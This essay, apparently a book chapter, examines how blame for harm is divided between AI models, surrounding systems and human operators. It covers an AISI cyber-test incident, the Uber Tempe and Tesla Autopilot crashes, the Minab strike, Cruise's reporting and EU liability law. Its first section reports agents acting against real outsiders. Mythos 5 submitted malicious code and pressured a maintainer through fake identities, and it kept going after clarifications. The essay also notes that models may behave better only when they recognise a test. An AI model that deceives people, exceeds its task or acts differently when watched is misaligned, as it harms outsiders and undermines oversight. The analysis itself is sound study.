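In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer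 refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| Part | Who controlled it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's parameters and architecture | Anthropic | The model acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs |
| Cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) | Anthropic supplies them; AISI had them off for the test | They could not block anything |
| Internet access | AISI | It was open so that agents could download tools |
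| Task instructions | AISI | In some runs they wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and they didn't forbid deceiving people |
| Monitoring | AISI | General security monitoring detected the activity afterwards, but nothing watched the runs live |
| The project's maintainer | Nobody in the test | The maintainer caught the code and rejected it |

Under Sun and colleagues' definition, only the first row is the model. Internet access passes the but-for test, because no agent could have reached an outsider without it. The faulty instructions are a weaker explanation, because AISI found that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

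The name "Mythos 5" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean either the trained model alone or the model together with the classifiers that normally accompany it. AISI points out that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, so the events don't show what a customer would have seen.

The choice of model seems to have made a large difference. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35, or about 3%, and the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. These rates are not fully reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

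### What changed when AISI replayed the events

AISI later reran the critical moment in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a harness periodically summarizes an agent's earlier work so that the agent can continue. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue from there.

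The clarifications changed the information the model had but barely changed its behaviour. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. This makes it hard to blame the behaviour on a set-up that left the model confused about who was real.

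The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned about those three. But the other 22 matter for dividing responsibility, because they suggest that a plain prohibition, which AISI had not given, would usually have worked. AISI explained in August that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training (training to act as people intend). The underlying disagreement is whether a tester must state such a limit or a model's developer must make sure the model observes it unprompted.

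Other models went through the same replay. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, if asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. Only Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to attack somebody outside the task. The fault is therefore not unique to Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 showed it most often.

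The wording of the original summary in the replay is hard to assign to either the model or the rest of the product. It contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people as simulated, and the researchers replaced them with neutral wording before running their tests. The summary belongs to the system because it isn't a trained parameter, but its wording matched what Mythos 5 had been writing during the run. The harness carried the model's earlier mistake forward and presented it as background information.

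### What AISI and Anthropic each counted as the model's part

Anthropic's emphasis changed over three months. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company focused on testing, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others to "a failure of operational security" and to two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

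In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recorded that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. The company then focused on what the behaviour revealed about the model, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). That criticism is of the model's own conduct, and the fact that AISI enabled internet access doesn't rebut it.

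AISI moved in a similar direction. In August it conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and it listed its own faults alongside the model's persistence. In October, AISI (2026) treated alignment as another aspect of the incident, separate from the test's security. It also insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a requirement that also follows from STPA's worst-case assumption.

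So the two organisations largely agree on the division, and each accepts some fault on its own side, unlike Amazon in its handling of the Cost Explorer outage. Cooperation may explain part of the difference, because a few researchers from each organisation could study the full transcripts and the two groups discussed their findings. Neither organisation is disinterested, though, since AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in models and Anthropic sells the newer models that did better in the replay. METR, an independent evaluator, is also to review the incident.

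XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit alignment, because the newer Anthropic models recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test. If recognising the test explains the improvement, the improvement depends on something in the environment and might disappear in ordinary use.

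### Defective components in EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

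A component can be an intangible item or a digital service that the product needs in order to work. That is broad enough to cover a language model that an app contacts over the internet. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration.

Imagine a family uses an app to tidy its photo collection. The app relies on another company's model, which issues a command to delete the originals, and the app carries it out without asking. The family pays a specialist to recover as many photos as possible.

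The family can claim against the app's developer, because a court would probably find that an app that destroys photos without being asked is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The family can also claim against the model's developer if the model itself was defective. Where both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, and they can decide between themselves how to divide it.

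The model's developer has a defence against liability if the product's defect comes from the product's design or from instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. It would argue that any sensible app asks before deleting photos. The app's developer would answer that a good model doesn't issue such commands. Courts have yet to decide under the new rules whether the surrounding system or the model brought out the harmful output, which is the same question that arose with AlienChat.

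Several other provisions reduce the advantage of drawing a small boundary:

- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's mistake also contributed. The victim's own fault can reduce the amount.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape by proving that the defect arrived later, with an update.
- A court may have to presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

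The third provision matters most for models, since a family has no realistic way of examining trained parameters.

The directive would have done little for PocketOS even if it had applied in April, because only natural persons can claim under it and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A company that loses its customer database has to rely on its contracts or on other national law. So for most of the incidents discussed so far, the terms of service set the boundary that matters legally.

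### Who benefits from a narrow or a wide line

A developer that sells only a model usually benefits from a narrow definition of "model", because the fewer parts the definition includes, the more causes of failure become the responsibility of the company that built the product around it. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a missing filter or a badly written prompt is a fault in the system, so the model's developer can leave it to its customers.

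The narrow definition also prevents that developer from citing safeguards outside the parameters as evidence that its model is safe. If classifiers stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, the claim that "the model" refuses to help is true only of the wider system. Companies have a motive to define the model broadly when they describe their products and narrowly after an accident, and regulators could reasonably hold them to one definition in both cases.

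App developers benefit from a wide definition of "model" when something goes wrong, because more of the product becomes their supplier's responsibility. But the same definition could turn a small firm that trains an adapter into a provider of models, with duties written for much larger companies. The Product Liability Directive protects small software firms by letting a small component maker agree with its customer that the customer won't recover compensation from it afterwards. This agreement doesn't affect the victim's own claim.

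People who are harmed nearly always benefit from the widest boundary, because they can then show that the product as a whole was unsafe and leave the companies to argue about its parts. PocketOS would have had the same interest, as a customer of several vendors that could each blame another. The boundary matters least when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because that company is responsible for faults on either side.

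## Whether the human operator counts as part of the system

When a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, Uber had written the driving software, ran the car and employed the operator behind the wheel. Dividing the blame between suppliers therefore mattered less than in the PocketOS deletion. The operator was hard to classify because an analyst can count her as a component of the system under test, as its user, or as part of its environment.

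### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road at about 10 pm, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

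| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted, outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
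| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never identified Herzberg as crossing the road. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which it registered as stationary because it had no history for it. If a label lasted long enough, the software assigned a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Uber did not include crossing outside a crosswalk in the goals for pedestrians, although its operators told investigators that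 they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a sharper change in braking than Uber allowed. The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, called *action suppression*, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began.

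Once that second had passed, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that case, the system was designed to issue an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to a little under 20 mph, according to a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

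The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it was whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had arranged this because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, a car with the emergency braking on avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

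The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start acting to prevent the crash.

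### What the board and the prosecutors decided

NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its statement of probable cause still singles out one person. The cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment", and the automated system as well, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The board named three contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group:

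- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The National Transportation Safety Board described Uber's failings as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed contributing factors outside the company, namely "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" (the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, had methamphetamine in her blood) and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

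The statement covers the discarded tracking history, the one-second pause and the disabled Volvo braking only as things that better risk assessment might have caught. The board's analysis discusses all three, but of these its findings include only the disabled Volvo braking. The findings also include the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and the design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. The NTSB reasoned that errors are to be expected in software still under development, so what matters is whether the developer has put enough safeguards in place.

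That is sensible advice for a developer, but it also treats the machine's errors as background conditions and leaves the human error as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement that causes be abnormal has the same effect. But if expected errors don't count as causes, the operator's arguably shouldn't either, because the board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is the tendency to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it seems. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

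Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between the operator and the company. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Hers was the only criminal conviction. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

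### Component, user or environment

| Operator counted as | System | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Uber's test operation, including the operator and her supervisors | The operation failed, because one part was unreliable in a known way and nobody checked it |
| User | The car and its software | User error, because she broke the rules for using it |
| Environment | The car and its software, under worst-case conditions | Unsafe design, because the car withheld braking when nobody was watching the road |

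The first row is closest to how Uber had designed the test. During the one-second pause, the operator was the main protection against a crash. Uber also had reason to know how this component failed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them, but it seldom reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

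"User" fits her less well, because a user normally chooses a product for her own purposes, but Uber paid this operator to watch for its product's mistakes. Calling someone a user also doesn't have to end an inquiry. Rules for medical devices, for example, include user error among the things a manufacturer must report.

Leaving the operator outside the system excuses the machine only if the analyst also assumes that the operator will do the job perfectly. Amazon cleared Kiro by leaving its engineer outside the boundary. In STPA, leaving the operator out counts against the machine, because the analyst must assume the worst about everything outside the system. The worst case here is an operator who isn't looking, and a car that relies on her at that moment is hazardous however well she was trained.

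Uber's changes after the crash matched the first and third rows. It restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking on by moving its own radars to another frequency, and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. These changes are evidence of what Uber could have done earlier, although Uber ran the simulation itself.

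### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes cases where responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. The term compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

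She compares high-profile accidents with the media coverage of them. A cur.at summary of the research names two of the cases, Three Mile Island and the Air France crash of 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel misled the operators, and the reactor's manufacturer blamed them. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had seldom had to fly the aircraft by hand at that altitude, stalled it.

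Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that US rules make pilots legally responsible even while software controls nearly everything the aircraft does. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same regulation that makes the pilot in command responsible also makes the pilot the final authority over the flight. The crumple zone better describes jobs that carry responsibility without that authority.

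Case studies like these can show that the pattern exists and how it works, but they can't show how common it is, because Elish chose accidents that were already famous. Calling the blame "misattributed" also takes for granted how much control the person had, which is the difficult question and has to be settled first.

The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description, because the operator was the only person convicted even though her employer had removed several safeguards. But she had the steering wheel, the brakes and a clear view of the road, so her control was not limited in the way the Three Mile Island operators' was.

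### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

Elish's account suggests that people will blame the human too readily. Awad and colleagues tested this with invented crashes in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; journal version 2020). Participants read about a car that hit and killed a pedestrian, then judged how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The cars had a main driver and a secondary driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. One study compared four such arrangements, and another compared the two that paired a human with a machine to an ordinary car and a fully autonomous car.

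There were two kinds of crashes. In a *bad intervention*, the main driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly took over. Participants blamed the driver who intervened, whether human or machine. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. Participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human in these crashes, but blamed the two drivers similarly when both were human or both were machines.

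The comparison with matched pairs makes the result persuasive. In a missed intervention, correcting either error would have saved the pedestrian, so each driver has a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. The structure of the accident gives no reason to treat the two drivers differently, and participants did so only when one was human and the other a machine. Tempe was a missed intervention, so the finding predicts that the public would blame the operator more than the software.

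*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reported the reverse in a later experiment. Participants tended to blame the machine driver more, regardless of the type of accident or which driver was in the main role. The direction of the bias therefore isn't settled, and it may depend on how the stories are worded or who reads them. Participants in both experiments were also told exactly who had erred, whereas jurors have to work that out from disputed evidence.

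The 2021 paper also warns that a company that expects blame for bad interventions may build a more passive safety system, one that lets accidents happen when it could have stepped in. Uber's stated reason for its one-second pause was false alarms, not blame, but the result was a system of this kind. It avoided unnecessary braking but relied on a person to brake when needed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

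In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to quantify how blame should be divided between a driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

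Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts total compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes 33% of that total, about $42.6 million, so liability was not joint and several. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

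The claimants argued that the car's design had to allow for a distracted driver. They said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. Tesla treated McGee as a user who had ignored the instructions he was given.

That defence had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury put no blame on Tesla. Marquette University Law School notes that *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. This plausibly mattered, because the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

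*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups, makes the best case for Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and according to the brief, no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards beside the road would also have made cars stop for things that weren't there, the same problem that led Uber to add its pause. These are good arguments against requiring the extra braking, but they are weaker against a block on Autopilot, which needs no new ability to detect hazards. However, McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

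The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive award partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a party's share of responsibility measures its contribution to the crash relative to the other party's, while punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved. A company with a third of the responsibility could have behaved very badly or only a little carelessly. Electrek, an electric-car news site, considers it important that the jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and could compare the company's marketing of Autopilot with what the system did.

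In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to cancel the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to iFeng's report on their brief (2026). If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

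The 67–33 split is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding, but a single verdict can't confirm it. The jurors may have blamed McGee more because he had his foot on the accelerator, rather than because he was human.

### When the person could have prevented the harm

Some operators deserve the blame they get. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Calling that driver a crumple zone would ignore the most direct cause of the crash. Excusing people who had a duty to act also harms those they were meant to protect, because supervision is useless as a safeguard if nobody expects the supervisor to pay attention.

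A workable test is whether the operator had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. This test adapts the conditions for control that Thomas lists for any controller.

*Time* runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when acting would have helped, and it must be long enough for an ordinary person to notice, decide and act. *Information* means a correct picture of the situation, or one that the person could have got by doing the job as instructed. *Authority* means being able to stop the process and being allowed to. A manager who punishes every unnecessary stop takes away some of that authority, even if the stop button works.

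| Person | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Tempe | Two to four seconds, if attentive | Clear view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Could take over at once by steering or braking |
| Operators at Three Mile Island | More than two hours | Wrong, because the panel light indicated that the open valve had closed | Could control the pumps |
| Engineer in the Cost Explorer outage | Unknown, since AWS hasn't clarified what Kiro asked | Wrong about how much the role permitted | Could have refused, if Kiro asked |

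The Tempe operator meets all three conditions, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible. The Three Mile Island operators do not meet the information condition, and responsibility for that lies with whoever designed and approved the panel. Whether it is fair to hold the engineer responsible depends on the missing details of the authorisation request. Mentioning the live environment in the request might have corrected the mistaken belief about the role, but a request only for permission to continue would not have.

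The test also applies to organisations, so finding an operator responsible doesn't clear everyone else. Uber had months to act, footage of its operators and full control over the staffing of its cars. The operator's share of responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, just as the missing backup and the delete command could each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

The time condition should account for how hard it is to stay attentive while watching a machine that rarely fails. Two to four seconds is enough for a driver who is already paying attention. But this operator was alone on a route she had covered 73 times, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that many people can't stay attentive for a whole shift in those conditions. That would have been a strong defence if her mind had wandered, but it is weaker because she chose to stream a television show, which her employer had forbidden.

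### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed about 160 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it, which US forces were attacking.

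The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

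Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' verdict in its headline, but its details suggest that "humans" is too broad a category. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If these accounts are right, the people who approved the strike lacked correct information, and more of the responsibility lies with those who maintained the data and decided what checks to run. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder also suggest that automatically comparing targets with public maps could flag such errors, so the lack of such software may have been one of the causes.

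Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. He also said that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed Anthropic's "red lines", the uses that the company refuses to allow, according to *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, which Iran Herald republished from the Russian state broadcaster RT. A human's final decision establishes that the person had authority, but not that they had correct information or enough time to question the target. Semafor describes the system as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes.

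The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed, and lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November. Until it does, the public has no official account of who last checked the data, what Maven and Claude contributed, or how long the reviewers had before they approved the target.

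## How far back in time and causes an investigation goes

The published accounts of the Minab strike trace its causes back to different points. A reader can stop at the officers who approved the target, at the outdated data they used, or at whoever decided not to compare that data with public maps. A *stop rule* is the principle, stated or not, by which an investigator stops looking for earlier causes. Like a list of components, it sets a boundary. An inquiry also needs a boundary in time, so somebody has to decide when the event began and ended.

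### Why investigators stop where they do

Every cause has causes of its own, so the events themselves don't determine where an investigation should stop. According to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, the search usually ends when the analyst finds a cause familiar enough to pass as an explanation (such as a careless operator), finds a cause they know how to fix, or runs out of evidence. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (1991), he calls this stop rule pragmatic and notes that it has ethical and legal as well as theoretical implications.

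Which causes are familiar and which are fixable depend on who is investigating. In the Cost Explorer outage, a manager responsible for access controls could fix the misconfigured role and might reasonably stop there. An engineer who builds Kiro could change how the agent chooses between repairs and might stop at the deletion. The two could honestly reach different verdicts.

Investigators also take assumptions from their manuals. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined several accident investigation manuals and found that each contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes that investigators find reflect those assumptions, which the researchers call "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". All the manuals used complex but linear models. An investigator who follows such a manual may have nowhere to record an unsafe interaction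 between working parts, which Leveson's methods are designed to find. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns in a safety bulletin that these models are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised".

Investigators' choice of cause can also depend on which repairs are available. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) draws on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators and reports that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", where a practical remedy already existed. A small interview study can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that some reports list the causes somebody was ready to fix.

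### Twelve seconds in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. A reconstruction in the report, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, gives these times.

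| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph, while the taxi travels at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, with the taxi 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake, from about 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph |
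| 1.78 | The taxi stops for the first time |
| 5.8 | Moving again, the taxi registers a mismatch between its wheels and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on, having reached 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the taxi's first impact. To avoid it, the taxi would have had to request braking by the time the pedestrian landed in its lane. Cruise went a little further in a blog post, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

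The dragging had different causes. The software wrongly registered a collision from the side, and it was programmed to respond to that by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but a labelling error in its map kept the software from recognising this. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

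All this is probably most accurately described as one incident containing three harmful events: the Nissan's impact, the taxi's impact and the dragging. Less than 12 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the taxi's final stop, and the Nissan driver's conduct was a but-for cause of all three events. But the dragging needs its own explanation, because both impacts would still have happened if the taxi had stayed where it first stopped. The case against Cruise's software is weak for the taxi's impact and strong for the dragging.

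The San Francisco police found the Nissan driver, who fled, "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian. A single ranking for the whole incident can't show who was at fault for the dragging, during which neither of them made a new mistake. The injuries from each stage are harder to separate than the causes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that the dragging increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it.

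Early public accounts began and ended at different moments. The fire department's news release described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and omitted the Nissan, so the incident appeared to begin with the taxi. Cruise showed journalists a video that stopped just before the taxi hit her, so the incident appeared to end with the Nissan. Cruise's chief executive had also picked out a four-second clip showing only the Nissan's impact, but the company didn't use it. The release and the video were accurate about the seconds they covered, but the release suggested that the taxi was to blame and the video suggested that the Nissan was.

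### What Cruise told its regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and let it "speak for itself". They discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments, but did not point it out to the DMV or to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In the NHTSA meeting, where the internet connection was also poor, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later.

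What the DMV saw is still in dispute. In its order of 24 October, which suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, the DMV said the video ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered the full video, with interruptions, but one remembered it as the DMV did. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video and that the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so this finding deserves some caution. Quinn Emanuel considered the question "really beside the point", because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone.

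The written reports to NHTSA led to an explicit disagreement about where a crash ends. In its instructions, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's first report, due within a day, and its ten-day update both omitted the dragging. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the description had to cover only the collision, not what the car did afterwards. Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading, which is hard to reconcile with the word "post-crash".

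The omission had other causes besides a narrow reading. The paralegal who drafted the first report said he didn't know about the dragging. He then filed the second report without a lawyer's review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA then asserted that the earlier reports had left out material information, and Cruise replied that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company also identified four reports that it had amended to complete their descriptions.

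### The 30-second rule

Cruise had to file these reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. As Quinn Emanuel quotes it, the order covers any crash that injured someone or damaged property if automated driving was on at some point "within 30 seconds of the crash". The test is involvement in the crash, so the order applied to Cruise even though the Nissan hit the pedestrian first.

The 30-second window prevents a company from excluding a crash because its software handed over control just before impact. Without it, a crash like Uber's in Tempe might go unreported if the operator took the wheel a second earlier. The exact length is arbitrary, but fixing it avoids arguments about the right length after each crash. NHTSA's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, kept the 30-second window and gave companies five days instead of one to file a first report on a serious crash.

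A company must report the crashes covered by the window and describe as much of each one as the instructions require. Cruise reported its crash but, in NHTSA's view, didn't describe enough of it. The causes of a crash may also lie further back than the window. The error in the taxi's map was there before the trip began, so an investigator who looked only at the last 30 seconds would see its effect without learning who had introduced it. Reports on other kinds of AI would need a different window. For example, 30 seconds would be far too short for a coding agent, whose mistake may surface weeks later.

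### The outages of November 2026

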